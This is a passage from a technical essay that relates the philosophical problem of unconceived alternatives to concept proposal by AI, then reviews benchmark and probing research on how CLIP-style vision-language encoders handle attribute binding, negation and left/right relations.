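Eliminative inference is the philosophers' term for ruling out candidates on a list and trusting what is left. It works well when the list can be completed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Only six baskets are possible, counting those with one kind of fruit, so a few more facts would show which one the person bought.

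The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding our grasp* (2006) that scientists are often in a worse position. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) sets out his argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if we can be reasonably sure that we have considered all the plausible alternatives.
2. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of plausible alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well.
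3. Present and future scientists will probably fail in the same way.
4. So there are probably serious rivals to our best theories that nobody has thought of, and we should not believe those theories literally where they concern remote parts of nature.

Stanford's main evidence for the second step comes from early theories of heredity. Darwin thought parents' features directly caused their offspring's features, and did not consider that both might have a common cause in the genetic material. Galton did not consider that the effect of a hereditary unit might depend on its relations to other units. Weismann did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to contain full copies of an organism's hereditary information. Stanford argues that these alternatives must have been plausible, because later scientists accepted them.

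Stanford's argument is narrower than general scepticism. Stanford sets aside evil demons and says that the bare possibility of a rival theory is no reason for doubt. In an earlier paper, Stanford argued that the rival need only fit the existing evidence, not all the evidence anyone could ever collect, as long as the same situation recurs with each new theory. The rebuilt tank photographs are a small example. New images can separate "tank" from "bright", but they help only someone who has thought of both.

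### Replies to Stanford

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2008 that Stanford had shown the limits of three individuals, not of science. Other scientists supplied the missing ideas fairly soon, and today's scientific community is much larger. Stanford answered that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no definite bounds, so no finite search would exhaust it.

Ruhmkorff replies that the history doesn't show this. If people often fail to notice tigers, it doesn't follow that there is always a tiger to notice. If each field has only a few plausible theories, and scientists are better at comparing theories than at thinking of them, then each discarded theory would have been replaced by one that nobody had thought of before, as in Stanford's cases. But each replacement would also have left fewer alternatives, which makes the current theory more likely to be true. Ruhmkorff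 adds that the three biologists are a biased sample, because they theorised about the same phenomena in succession and at most one of them could have been right. He concedes that defenders of current science still need to give a reason to think that no serious rival remains.

Other philosophers disagree about how much Stanford's argument adds to the older "pessimistic induction", which infers from the falsity of past theories that present ones are probably false too. Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, treats the argument as a version of that induction. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, defends it as the richer of the two because it explains why science falls short when it does. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, argues that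 this richer argument can draw on fewer historical cases. Stanford can't use cases in which scientists had already conceived the successor theory, or had not reached the old theory by eliminating rivals, and these include many of the best historical examples.

### How far the argument applies to a machine's list

The biggest difference is that the person who labelled the desks already knows the answer, whereas no one in Darwin's time could tell that the right theory of heredity was missing from those available. The labeller can say when the right description is missing from the candidate list, if the procedure lets them reject every entry and they don't settle for one that is merely close.

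We can also estimate how many rivals there are, which Ruhmkorff says we can't learn from Stanford's history. Ten objects on a desk form 90 ordered pairs, so 20 relations, such as "left of" and "larger than", give 1,800 phrases. If these phrases were unrelated to the labels, we would expect about two to survive by chance with the 10% noise allowance, and about 0.002 if the procedure allowed no errors. The number of plausible rivals therefore depends partly on how much error the procedure tolerates.

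A developer can also measure how often a proposer fails by giving it thousands of tasks with known answers, which is a far better sample than three biologists. The leading models tested in *HypoSpace* left out enough valid hypotheses for the omissions to matter. But the failure rate on a benchmark may not hold for the next person, whose concept may be stranger than any in the benchmark.

Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) ask in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* whether past scientists could have conceived the alternatives at all. They argue that if those scientists could not, Stanford's conclusion holds only for particular phases of theory change. The same question matters for a proposer, because asking for more suggestions may produce a concept it can express but left out. If it has no phrase for the concept, asking again won't help, and another person or model has to supply one.

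Nor does the lack of a guarantee make a list untrustworthy. Ruhmkorff imagines an investment manager with 999 successful portfolios and one failure. Her clients have good reason to trust her even though none of them can rule out being the unlucky one. Let $m$ be the share of lists that lack the intended concept, $L$ the cost of acting on the wrong concept and $c$ the cost of one more question. If the person would always notice the omission when asked, the question is worth asking when

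$$mL > c.$$

With $m = 0.001$, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would be more than a thousand times as bad as the inconvenience of the question. That is unlikely when someone is sorting holiday photographs, but quite possible when the chosen concept will filter millions of images for a medical study. Stanford's argument is a good reason to measure $m$ and to keep asking when the stakes are high, but it does not show that every list needs checking.

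### What each view predicts

The table gives the predictions for a concept that the model scores badly.

| View | Does a probe find it? | Does a better prompt find it? | Does a larger model find it? | Is asking the person needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer misreads the information | Yes, in the embedding or at least in the patch features | Rarely, because the comparison stays the same | Not reliably, if the scoring stays the same | Only to choose from the list, once the scorer is repaired |
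| A single embedding can't hold it | Not in the embedding, but perhaps in the patch features | No | Not if it has the same design | Yes, until the scorer uses patch features |
| The training data were too thin | Yes for the pairing of attributes and objects, perhaps not for rare concepts | Sometimes, if commoner words describe it | Yes, if its data cover more | Less often as models improve |
| No list is certainly complete | Perhaps, but only after someone has thought of the concept and labelled images for it | Only if someone thinks of the wording | More often, but never with certainty | Yes, if a mistake would be costly, with the option to reject every entry |

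The best way to tell whether the scorer is faulty or the embedding can't represent the concept is to train a probe on the pooled embedding and test it on new combinations. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear classifier may miss information that a more complex one would find. Comparisons with larger models are less informative, because those models usually also have different training data and often a different design. Only a model with the same design and scoring rule but broader data would show whether thin data is the cause. No result for a single concept can refute the claim that we can never be certain a list of concepts is complete. The relevant evidence is how often the intended concept is missing across many tasks.

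### Which views can be true together

The sharpest conflict is over whether pooling preserves which attributes belong to which objects. Pham and colleagues say that pooling loses this information completely, while Koishigarina and colleagues recover it from the pooled embedding, so they can't both be right about the same encoder.

Kang and colleagues and Uselis and colleagues disagree less directly than it seems, because they set different requirements. Uselis and colleagues require only that the concepts and objects in a scene score higher than those not in it. Kang and colleagues also require that images of the same object lie closer together than images of different objects. A space could meet the first requirement without meeting the stricter ones, so the successful synthetic models don't refute the proof. They do suggest that a scorer for candidate concepts may not need to meet all the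 requirements in the proof.

The explanations based on faulty scoring and thin data are compatible, and the same three researchers proposed both. Each encoder may record the pairing, but the two encoders may not learn a common rule for it from thin data. Pham and colleagues blame long captions and pooling, but they also accept part of the data explanation. Different concepts may also have different faults, so a developer could need a new scorer for "mug left of laptop" and more data for a regional dish.

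Stanford's argument is compatible with all three views about models. With better scorers, designs and data, a smaller share of lists would lack the intended concept, so an extra question would be worth asking less often.

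## Whether attributes are tied to the right objects

The first three views disagree largely about one weakness of dual encoders, which is binding, or recording which attribute belongs to which object. A model that binds can distinguish a red cube beside a blue sphere from a blue cube beside a red sphere. A model with bag-of-words behaviour registers "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" in both pictures and gives both the same score for "red cube".

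### From Winoground to SugarCrepe

Two benchmarks released in 2022 made the weakness widely known. Winoground, by Thrush and colleagues, gives a model two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and the model has to match each caption to its image. ARO, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, tests attributes, relations and word order on a larger scale by altering the caption while keeping the image the same. On ARO's attribute items, CLIP picks the right caption out of two only 63% of the time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also argued that a model can score well on ordinary image retrieval by treating a caption as a bag of words, presumably because few other pictures in a collection contain the same things.

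SugarCrepe (2023), by Hsieh and colleagues, showed that a text-only model could solve some of these caption tests without the image, because automatic swaps produce implausible captions like "the wall is leaning on the ladder". Hsieh and colleagues wrote more fluent wrong captions and filtered them so that plausibility no longer indicated the right answer. On their version, CLIP chose correctly 80% of the time when the wrong caption contained a replaced word, but only 62% of the time when it contained the same words swapped around.

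*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) points out that the two pictures in a Winoground pair come from separate searches of a photo library and differ in about 97% of their pixels. A model can therefore match them to captions by setting or style. Tests that change only the caption avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the image embedding would change if the scene did.

### Changing one thing in the picture

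Delisle and Perona therefore built a benchmark in which the two pictures show the same scene with a single change. It has 80 base scenes and 1,776 edited versions. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the scenes, edits and captions. An image model drew each scene and redrew it with one edit at a time, for example turning a red tin blue. Each edit changes only 8% of the pixels on average. Each scene has about 21 detectable objects, compared with five or six in earlier benchmarks. One of the two researchers checked every pair and discarded 22% of them.

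Each item produces four similarity scores. Let $s_{jk}$ be the score of caption $j$ with image $k$, so that $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ are the correct matches. The model passes if

$$\min(s_{11},s_{22})>\max(s_{12},s_{21}),$$

that is, if both correct matches score higher than both wrong ones. If the four scores were random, the two highest would be the two correct matches one time in six, so chance is 16.7%.

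All 22 dual encoders scored below chance. The best, SigLIP-2 SO400M, reached 13.9%, and an early CLIP model (B/32) reached 4.4%. The same SigLIP-2 model had scored 49.5% on BiVLC and 39.7% on ColorSwap, two earlier benchmarks with the same pass rule and chance level, so Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the reported progress comes from flaws in the tests. Their conclusion applies to the benchmarks that followed Winoground, since no dual encoder they tested beat chance on Winoground either.

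The scores vary greatly with the kind of edit.

| Edit | Pass rate across dual encoders |
|---|---|
| One object changes colour | 17.2–52.4% |
| Two objects swap colours | at most 5.8% for 21 models, 18.6% for one |
| One object changes material | 1.7–16.4% |
| Two objects swap materials | 0.0–4.3% |
| One object becomes another kind of object (14 models) | 5.0–29.7% |
| An object becomes transparent or opaque (14 models) | 0.3–2.3% |
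| An object appears or disappears | at most 5% |
| An object moves | at most 5% |

The pairs of rows for colour and material are the best evidence about binding. A model can detect that one tin has turned from red to blue just by noticing that the scene contains less red. But when a red tin and a blue bottle swap colours, both captions and both pictures contain the same colours and objects, so the model has to know which colour belongs to which object. Every model scored lower on swaps, even though recolouring two objects should be at least as visible as recolouring one, so the small size of the edits can't be the whole explanation.

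Only DreamLIP did better on colour swaps. Its developers gave each training image a long, detailed caption and matched the image with several short pieces of that caption. This fits the view that thin training data cause the problem, although one model isn't enough to confirm it.

Delisle and Perona take scores far below chance to mean that encoders systematically prefer the wrong pairing. There is another explanation. The pass rule is equivalent to requiring that

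$$\frac{s_{11}+s_{22}}{2}-\frac{s_{12}+s_{21}}{2}$$

be larger than the difference between the two captions' average scores, and also larger than the difference between the two images' average scores. A model with a fixed liking for one caption can therefore fail every item without ever preferring a wrong pairing. Suppose "a red tin and a blue bottle" scores 0.30 with its own picture and 0.29 with the other, while "a blue tin and a red bottle" scores 0.26 with its own and 0.25 with the other. Each caption ranks the pictures correctly, but the model fails, because the wrong match at 0.29 beats the right one at 0.26. Delisle and Perona found a fixed preference of this kind in CLIP on an older test of prepositions, where it ranked "on" above "under" almost whatever the picture showed. It was right on about half of the single choices and passed 1.2% of the items. So a pass rate near zero doesn't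 prove that the embeddings hold no trace of the pairing.

A scorer for candidate concepts compares many images with one phrase, so a fixed preference between captions matters less to it. Delisle and Perona also report separate results for this half of the test, where each caption has to rank its own picture above the other. The best model reached 29.6%, compared with 25% for chance, and most models were still below chance. A scorer that ranks photographs by such a phrase is therefore close to guessing when the photographs differ only in the detail the phrase describes.

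In a small trial on 200 items, three commercial generative models chose between two options at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, passed 42.5% of the items, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12%. Sonnet had written the captions, which may have helped it.

### The pairing can be read from each embedding

The matching test can't show whether the encoders fail to represent which attributes belong to which object or the comparison fails to detect it. Koishigarina and colleagues distinguished these possibilities using three sets of synthetic images, with two objects in each image. CLEVR shows coloured shapes. PUG:SPAR shows animals whose attributes depend on their position in the picture, so a model could use position as a shortcut. They removed this shortcut in PUG:SPARE by assigning the attributes at random.

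For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to predict that object's attribute. The probe for cubes, for example, predicts whether the cube is red, blue or one of six other colours.

| Images | Right caption of two, by text scoring | Right attribute, probe on image embeddings | Right attribute, probe on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
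| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Guessing gives 0.50 for the captions, but only about 0.12 for the probes on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE and 0.25 on PUG:SPAR, so the probes did well at the harder task. Koishigarina and colleagues used each pairing of attributes and objects in either training or testing, but not both, to make sure that the probes hadn't memorised the answers. But a probe for cubes can't predict a colour that no cube in its training set had. The held-out items are therefore presumably new combinations of two familiar objects, such as a red cube with a green sphere, where the training set included red cubes and green spheres only with other objects.

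To check that the probes weren't succeeding only because of the size of the embeddings, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to recognise every attribute in a scene without linking it to an object, and trained the same probes on them. The probes scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text on these encoders, compared with 0.96 and 1.00 on CLIP.

An embedding that held only the set of colours in a scene would narrow the cube's colour to two options, so a probe would be right about half the time, well above the 0.12 expected from guessing. The control encoders did better than that, so they must have held some information about the pairing. The fair measure of what CLIP adds is therefore its improvement over the control rather than over guessing. That improvement is large for images (0.66 to 0.96) but smaller for text (0.85 to 1.00).

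As the number of objects in a scene grew, the scores of probes on image embeddings fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while those of probes on text stayed above 0.8. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that this is because words remain separate tokens, whereas objects in a picture overlap. The scenes in CompoSET have about 21 objects each, so the high scores for two objects probably overstate how well image embeddings keep attributes paired with the right objects in an ordinary photograph of a desk.

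Some of this information does survive in cluttered pictures, though. In another experiment, borrowed from the psychology of visual search, each picture was full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained a single red sphere. Every picture contained red objects and spheres, so only the pairing of color and shape distinguished the red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture, while text scoring stayed at chance.

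Koishigarina and colleagues replaced CLIP's score $u\cdot v$ with $u\cdot Av$, where $u$ is the image embedding, $v$ is the text embedding and $A$ is a learned matrix. Accuracy at choosing between two captions rose to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.94 on the three sets. The matrix also made the image and text embeddings encode the pairing of attributes and objects more similarly. The cosine similarity between the directions used by the image probes and the text probes rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

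The repair worked only partly on photographs. A matrix trained on everyday photographs raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74 on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, but only from 0.63 to 0.69 on ARO's attribute items. Accuracy fell slightly on ordinary pictures of single objects, so a developer who used the matrix for every candidate would do slightly worse on the simple ones. Nobody has reported the matrix's score on CompoSET. NegCLIP, whose developers retrained CLIP's encoders on the same kind of swapped captions, passed 7.0% of CompoSET's items, compared with 4.4% for the CLIP model of the same size.

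### Why a probe succeeds where a rule fails

In their later work on binding, Uselis and colleagues studied how CLIP's embeddings represent which attributes belong to which objects. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. They then tested how well the sum of two object vectors reproduces the embedding of a scene with both objects, using $R^2$, the share of the variation between scenes that the sums account for.

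For CLIP's text embeddings, $R^2$ was 0.90, or 0.92 if an object could have a different vector in each position. The corresponding figures for image embeddings on PUG:SPARE were 0.75 and 0.84. An untrained network reached 0.47 and 0.69 on text and 0.47 and 0.53 on images, so much of the fit doesn't depend on training. Even so, subtracting one object's vector from a scene's embedding and adding another's gave an embedding that behaved like that of the altered scene, and on CLEVR it matched the right scene every time.

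An object's vector can in turn be broken down. For a scene of coloured shapes,

$$z_{\text{scene}}\approx\sum_{\text{objects}}\big(u_{\text{colour}}+u_{\text{shape}}+r_{\text{colour, shape}}\big),$$

where $r$ stands for whatever the vector of "red cube" contains beyond the vectors of "red" and "cube". If $r$ were zero, a scene and its colour-swapped twin would have the same embedding, because the sum would have the same terms in a different order. All the binding is therefore in the $r$ terms.

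These terms are small. When position is taken into account, colours and shapes alone explain 0.71 of the variation in the image embeddings, and whole objects explain 0.84. For text, the figures are 0.84 and 0.92. Cosine similarity mainly reflects the large shared part, but a probe can learn to ignore that part and rely on the small one. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vectors of the separate concepts from the image embeddings, a probe's accuracy at naming concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.05, but its accuracy at naming whole objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.85.

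The $r$ terms don't seem to follow a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes of objects left out of training. Once the training included more than 30% of the possible objects, the predicted embeddings carried the right colours and shapes over 80% of the time. They rarely carried the right pairing of colour and shape, with an accuracy of at most 20% on CLIP's image embeddings. Larger networks and other kinds of learner did no better. Uselis and colleagues concede that this measures complexity only relative to the learners they tried, so there may be a rule that none of those learners could find.

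This agrees with the earlier probe results. A probe for cubes is trained on cubes of each colour, so it can learn each $r$ term separately and recognise it alongside different objects, without learning a general rule. Matching pictures with captions requires such a rule because the image encoder and the text encoder learn their own $r$ terms, which need not agree for a combination that was rare or missing in training. The learned matrix can bring the two sets closer for combinations like those it was trained on, but probably not for a combination that neither encoder represents in a regular way. This is also a reason to doubt that a probe can replace text scoring when a person's concept is an unusual pairing.

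The encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, with a CLIP-style objective and cosine similarity, did learn a regular rule. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they could bind new ones. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, increasing the share of objects seen from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to near-perfect. In the main experiments both encoders read sequences of symbols, but training the scene encoder on pixels gave similar results.

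Uselis and colleagues identified the multiplicative form of this rule by comparing simple formulas for predicting the embeddings. A formula that only added concept vectors recovered the concepts but not their pairings, while one that also multiplied the vectors together recovered both. Across about 500 trained models, those that bound new objects well were the ones this second formula described well. When applied to CLIP, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the pairings.

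### The proof that no embedding space can do it

Kang and colleagues' impossibility proof seems to contradict this. They claim that no two of their four requirements, on content, binding, position and negation, can hold together. But their proofs only address conflicts between the content requirement and each of the other three.

The proof for binding makes these assumptions.

- The world is a small set of objects that don't overlap in meaning, each with one representative image and one text.
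- The encoders are perfect, in that they put every image and text at the best position available.
- The image of an object with an attribute, such as a red car, lies close to the typical image of the object.
- The attributes are equally natural for both objects. "Red" is as close to "car" as it is to "ball".

It then runs as follows, writing $\mathbf{i}(\cdot)$ for an image embedding and $\mathbf{t}(\cdot)$ for a text embedding.

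1. A picture of a car and a ball should be as close as possible to "car" and "ball" and as far as possible from all other objects. If the vectors for all the objects add up to roughly zero, the best position is in the direction of $\mathbf{i}(\text{car})+\mathbf{i}(\text{ball})$.
2. Painting an object red moves its embedding a little towards the word "red", so that $\mathbf{i}(\text{red car})=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(\text{car})+p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$ for a small $\delta$. The step $p$ depends only on $\delta$ and on how close "red" is to the object, so it is the same for the ball. Black works the same way, with a step $q$.
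3. By step 1, the picture of a red car and a black ball is then, up to scale,

$$(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(\text{car})+\mathbf{i}(\text{ball})\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})+q\,\mathbf{t}(\text{black}).$$

4. The picture of a black car and a red ball gives exactly the same expression, so the two embeddings are identical.

Steps 1 and 2 set every $r$ term in the earlier formula to zero, but the requirements don't force this. They are only that a picture of a car and a ball must be closer to "car" than to words for absent objects, and that pictures of differently coloured cars must be closer to one another than to a picture of a ball. A whole region of the space satisfies both requirements. The proof puts each picture at the single best point of that region, and that point doesn't encode which attribute goes with which object.

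A small example with five coordinates meets the requirements for both content and binding. "Car", "ball", "red" and "black" have one coordinate each, and the fifth represents the pairing. Car and red count as +1, and ball and black as −1. Each object's number is multiplied by its color's number, and the fifth coordinate is 0.15 times the sum of these products.

| Picture | car | ball | red | black | pairing |
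|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car, black ball | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| black car, red ball | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

After scaling to unit length, both pictures have a similarity of 0.66 with "car" and with "ball" and zero with any other object, so the embeddings still show which objects are present. Their similarity to each other is 0.92. A caption embedded by the same rule would score 1 with its own picture and 0.92 with the other. Adding the fifth coordinate lowers the similarity with "car" from 0.68 to 0.66, so the trade-off between content and binding can be slight. The fifth coordinate comes from a multiplying rule of the sort that Uselis and colleagues found in their successful models.

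Kang and colleagues tested whether their result survives when the embeddings also contain random noise, and the two pictures stayed almost identical. But random noise carries no information about the pairing, so this test doesn't cover a component that training added to encode the pairing. Step 1 also has a problem, because vectors spread perfectly evenly around the origin add up to zero, but a thousand random unit vectors add up to a vector about 32 units long.

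Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion. If CLIP gave colour-swapped pictures identical embeddings, the probes of Koishigarina and colleagues could not have reached 0.95 on images without the position shortcut. Kang and colleagues also say that re-projecting the embeddings can't restore binding, but a learned matrix, which is a re-projection, restored it on all three synthetic sets. The models that Uselis and colleagues trained recognised concepts and objects together, using unit vectors and cosine similarity. The impossibility result therefore seems to describe what happens when training rewards only recognising content. CLIP was trained in roughly this way, but the result is no reason to expect every single-vector model to fail.

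Their alternative scorer, which uses the similarity between every word and every image patch, helps in practice whether or not the proof holds. On a test that pairs objects with colours, it raised accuracy from 63.1% to 95.7%. On a harder test with coloured shapes, its accuracy was only 39.9%, compared with 20.2% for plain CLIP and 25% for chance. It was worse than CLIP at naming flowers in photographs, with 43.7% accuracy compared with 67.7%, so a developer would want to use it only for candidates that involve a pairing.

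### Counting and negation

Dual encoders also handle number words and "no" poorly. The models in Delisle and Perona's benchmark mostly fail on edits that change quantity. When an object appeared or disappeared, the average pass rate for 14 models was 0.3% with short captions and 2.5% with long ones. Kang and colleagues found that the average similarity between a photograph and the names of the objects in it also falls as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, an image of random noise was about as close to the names as the photograph was.

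Kang and colleagues also tested negation on NegBench, where random guessing scores 25%. Two versions of CLIP scored between 38% and 42%, SigLIP between 26% and 30%, and their own patch-based scorer 49%. NegCLIP did worse than plain CLIP, even though it was trained on swapped captions.

The proof for negation puts "no dog" at the point opposite "dog". This makes "no dog" and "no cat" exactly as similar as "dog" and "cat", although they should be more similar, since both are true of most pictures. The proof has the same gap as the one for binding. It requires only that "no dog" be farther from "dog" than from any other text. Shifting all the negated texts slightly in the same direction would still meet that requirement and would make them more alike.

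When a system is choosing from a list of candidates, negation is easier to work around than binding. The system can score "contains a laptop" and reverse the answer, so the encoder never has to process "no". It can also count with an object detector. Text scoring has no similar workaround for binding, because scoring "red" and "cube" separately and combining the answers ignores which object is red, just as a bag of words does.

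### "Red cube" on the candidate list

Suppose a person labels pictures that each contain one cube and one sphere, and the intended concept is "contains a red cube". The proposer names this concept easily, but the scorer accepts any picture with a cube and something red in it. If each object independently has one of eight equally likely colours, one picture in eight has a red cube, but 15 in 64 have a red object of either shape. Only 53% of the pictures the scorer accepts therefore contain a red cube. If each picture has ten objects, only one of them a cube, the share drops to 17%.

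The person's labels probably won't reveal this. Suppose they label ten pictures with a red cube and ten without. The scorer gets all the positives right and misjudges a negative only if its sphere is red, which happens one time in eight. It has an 88% chance of making at most two errors, and the 10% noise allowance from the desk example permits two. So "red cube" stays on the list, usually at the top, and the person chooses it.

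As with the "happy" signs, the search for disagreements doesn't help. The scorer gives "red cube" the same answers as "a cube and something red", so the system has no reason to ask about a blue cube with a red sphere.

A developer can test for the fault directly with CompoSET's method. An image model swaps the colours of two objects in one of the person's positive pictures, and the scorer rates both versions. If the score for "red cube" hardly changes, the scorer isn't detecting which colour belongs to which object, and the developer can pass that candidate to a different scorer or ask the person about the altered picture. This works only when the candidate's wording shows which two things to swap, as "red cube" does. If the person can't yet put the concept into words, nobody knows which swap to try.

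## Whether spatial relations survive in the embedding

Spatial relations raise the same difficulty as coloured cubes, because "mug left of laptop" and "laptop left of mug" use the same words for the same objects. What's Up, a 2023 benchmark by Kamath, Hessel and Chang, isolates this problem. Its photographs show an object to the left of a chair, for example, then to its right, on it and under it, and the model has to pick the correct caption for each. CLIP-like models did badly on such tests, and worst on left and right.

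Newer encoders do no better. In 2026 Li and colleagues tested nine families of encoder, including SigLIP-2 and three models fine-tuned to account for word order, on 3,918 left/right items from ARO. Each model had to choose between a caption and the same caption with the two nouns swapped. All nine scored between 48.8% and 51.3%, where guessing gives 50%. On What's Up, with four captions to choose from, they scored between 27.0% and 34.6%, where guessing gives 25%.

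A score near chance doesn't show whether the relation is absent from the embedding or present but unreachable. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) devised tests to distinguish the two cases and found that both occur, but with different kinds of pictures.

### The part of an embedding that a mirror reverses

Mirroring a photograph exchanges left and right and changes little else. Let $z(I)$ be the pooled embedding of an image $I$, and $z(FI)$ the embedding of its mirror image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou split the embedding into

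$$z^{+}=\tfrac12\big(z(I)+z(FI)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad z^{-}=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big).$$

The photograph's embedding is $z^{+}+z^{-}$ and the mirror image's is $z^{+}-z^{-}$, so mirroring leaves $z^{+}$ unchanged and reverses $z^{-}$. For any direction $w$ along which a scorer might measure the two pictures,

$$w\cdot z(I)-w\cdot z(FI)=2\,w\cdot z^{-}(I),$$

because $z^{+}$ cancels in the subtraction. A linear scorer can therefore tell a photograph from its mirror image only through the reversed part. This includes text scoring, in which $w$ is the embedding of a phrase.

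Suppose a photo of a desk has the embedding (0.999, 0.05, 0) and its mirror image has (0.999, −0.05, 0). The part that changes sign in the mirror image has length 0.05, about what Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured in real encoders. A probe that uses only the second coordinate separates the two images perfectly. But if the embedding of "mug left of laptop" is (0.3, 0, 0.95), both images score 0.30 against it, so this phrase can't be used to distinguish them.

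The split also served as a check on their software. A classifier that sees only $z^{+}$ has to give a photograph and its mirror image the same label, so it must be right exactly half the time, and it was on all ten encoders they tested. (MirrorCLIP, a method for suppressing written words in pictures, throws the reversed part away, and presumably some of the information about left and right goes with it.)

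### A million captions

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained linear probes on the 206 left/right photographs in What's Up and tested them on object pairs held out of training. Probes that used only the reversed part of the embedding identified the relation correctly 77% to 99% of the time, depending on the encoder. Probes that used the whole embedding were correct 65% to 94% of the time, presumably because the unchanged part adds irrelevant features that a probe trained on so few images can overfit.

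Text scoring on the same photographs stayed at chance. If the test is to rank a photograph above its mirror image, an encoder may prefer one of the two whatever the caption. One SigLIP-2 model picked the correct image only 35% of the time, but it picked the same image just as often when the caption named the opposite relation. The caption had no effect, so the low score did not show that the model consistently confused left with right. To correct for such preferences, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou counted only the difference that the caption made. On this measure, where chance is 0.5, the ten encoders scored between 0.47 and 0.51.

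Rewording the captions left most encoders near chance. The best of 22 ordinary phrasings reached only 0.48 to 0.56 on new object pairs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou then generated a million captions, chose the best pair of captions for each encoder on half of the object pairs and tested it on the other half. Nine encoders had medians from 0.49 to 0.56. The tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, whose image encoder is a convolutional network, reached a median of 0.68 over 20 different splits of the objects. Its winning caption included the words "lies on the left-hand side of the the chair", with "the" repeated. No person would type this and no proposer is likely to suggest it, so the concept is practically out of reach in that encoder too.

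A finite search can't rule out a better caption for the other nine, but the geometry explains why ordinary ones fail. If the embeddings of left and right photographs form two clouds of the same shape, the accuracy of scoring along a direction $\delta$ is

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}}\right),$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the vector between the centres of the clouds, $\Sigma$ describes their spread and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A direction scores well if it runs along $\Delta\mu$ and the clouds are narrow in that direction. This formula predicted the observed left/right accuracies with an average error of 0.016. At the best possible direction it gives 0.935, whereas the captions achieved 0.502. The direction between ordinary "left" and "right" captions was nearly perpendicular to the one that separates the photographs,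 with a cosine of at most 0.08 on any encoder. The odd caption that worked on ConvNeXt-CLIP was still far from parallel to $\Delta\mu$, at a cosine of 0.13 compared with 0.02 for an ordinary phrasing.

### What pooling loses

A probe can succeed on What's Up without telling the two objects apart. The reference object usually stays in the middle while the other moves from side to side, so the probe would only need to detect which side has an object on it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou don't discuss this shortcut, which is inferred from how the photographs look, but their next experiment removes it.

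They cut two objects out of photographs and pasted them onto a plain background in four arrangements, with object A to the right of object B, below it, to its left and above it. The objects stay upright and the same distance apart. The two pictures with the objects side by side use the same two positions and differ only in which object is on the left. They made 300 such sets of four pictures.

| What a reader has to find | Source | Accuracy | Chance |
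|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, or one above the other | pooled embedding | 0.998–1.000 | 0.50 |
| Which of the two is on the left | pooled embedding | 0.46–0.59 | 0.50 |
| Which of the four arrangements | pooled embedding | 0.48–0.51 | 0.25 |
| Which of the four arrangements | text scoring | 0.25–0.31 | 0.25 |
| Which of the four arrangements | patch features | 0.81–0.99 | 0.25 |

The third row matches what we would expect from a reader that knows the axis but guesses the direction, and so is right half the time. To check that a linear probe wasn't too weak, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tried small neural networks and two other flexible classifiers. These failed too, except for one result slightly above their cutoff on an older convolutional CLIP model. The same classifiers recovered an artificial signal of the same strength almost perfectly. In these pictures, the direction is missing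 from the pooled embedding but present in the patch features.

They also tested cluttered photographs, using VSR, a 2023 benchmark of true and false statements about everyday scenes. On its 1,224 left/right items, a probe on the pooled embedding scored between 0.48 and 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing from the text alone. On the most common pairs of objects, the pooled probe did no better (0.48 to 0.54), but a scorer that used patch features reached 0.72 to 0.75. A real desk, with papers, a lamp and perhaps two mugs, resembles these pictures more than the tidy ones in What's Up. Colour probes also lost accuracy as the number of objects grew.

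### Scoring by position

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's repair computes the arrangement from the patches. Give each of the $N$ patches a horizontal coordinate $x_j$, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and let $p_j$ be its feature vector in the space shared with text. For each image they store two additional vectors, one for left and right and one for above and below. The left/right vector is proportional to

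$$X_I=\frac1N\sum_{j}x_j\,p_j .$$

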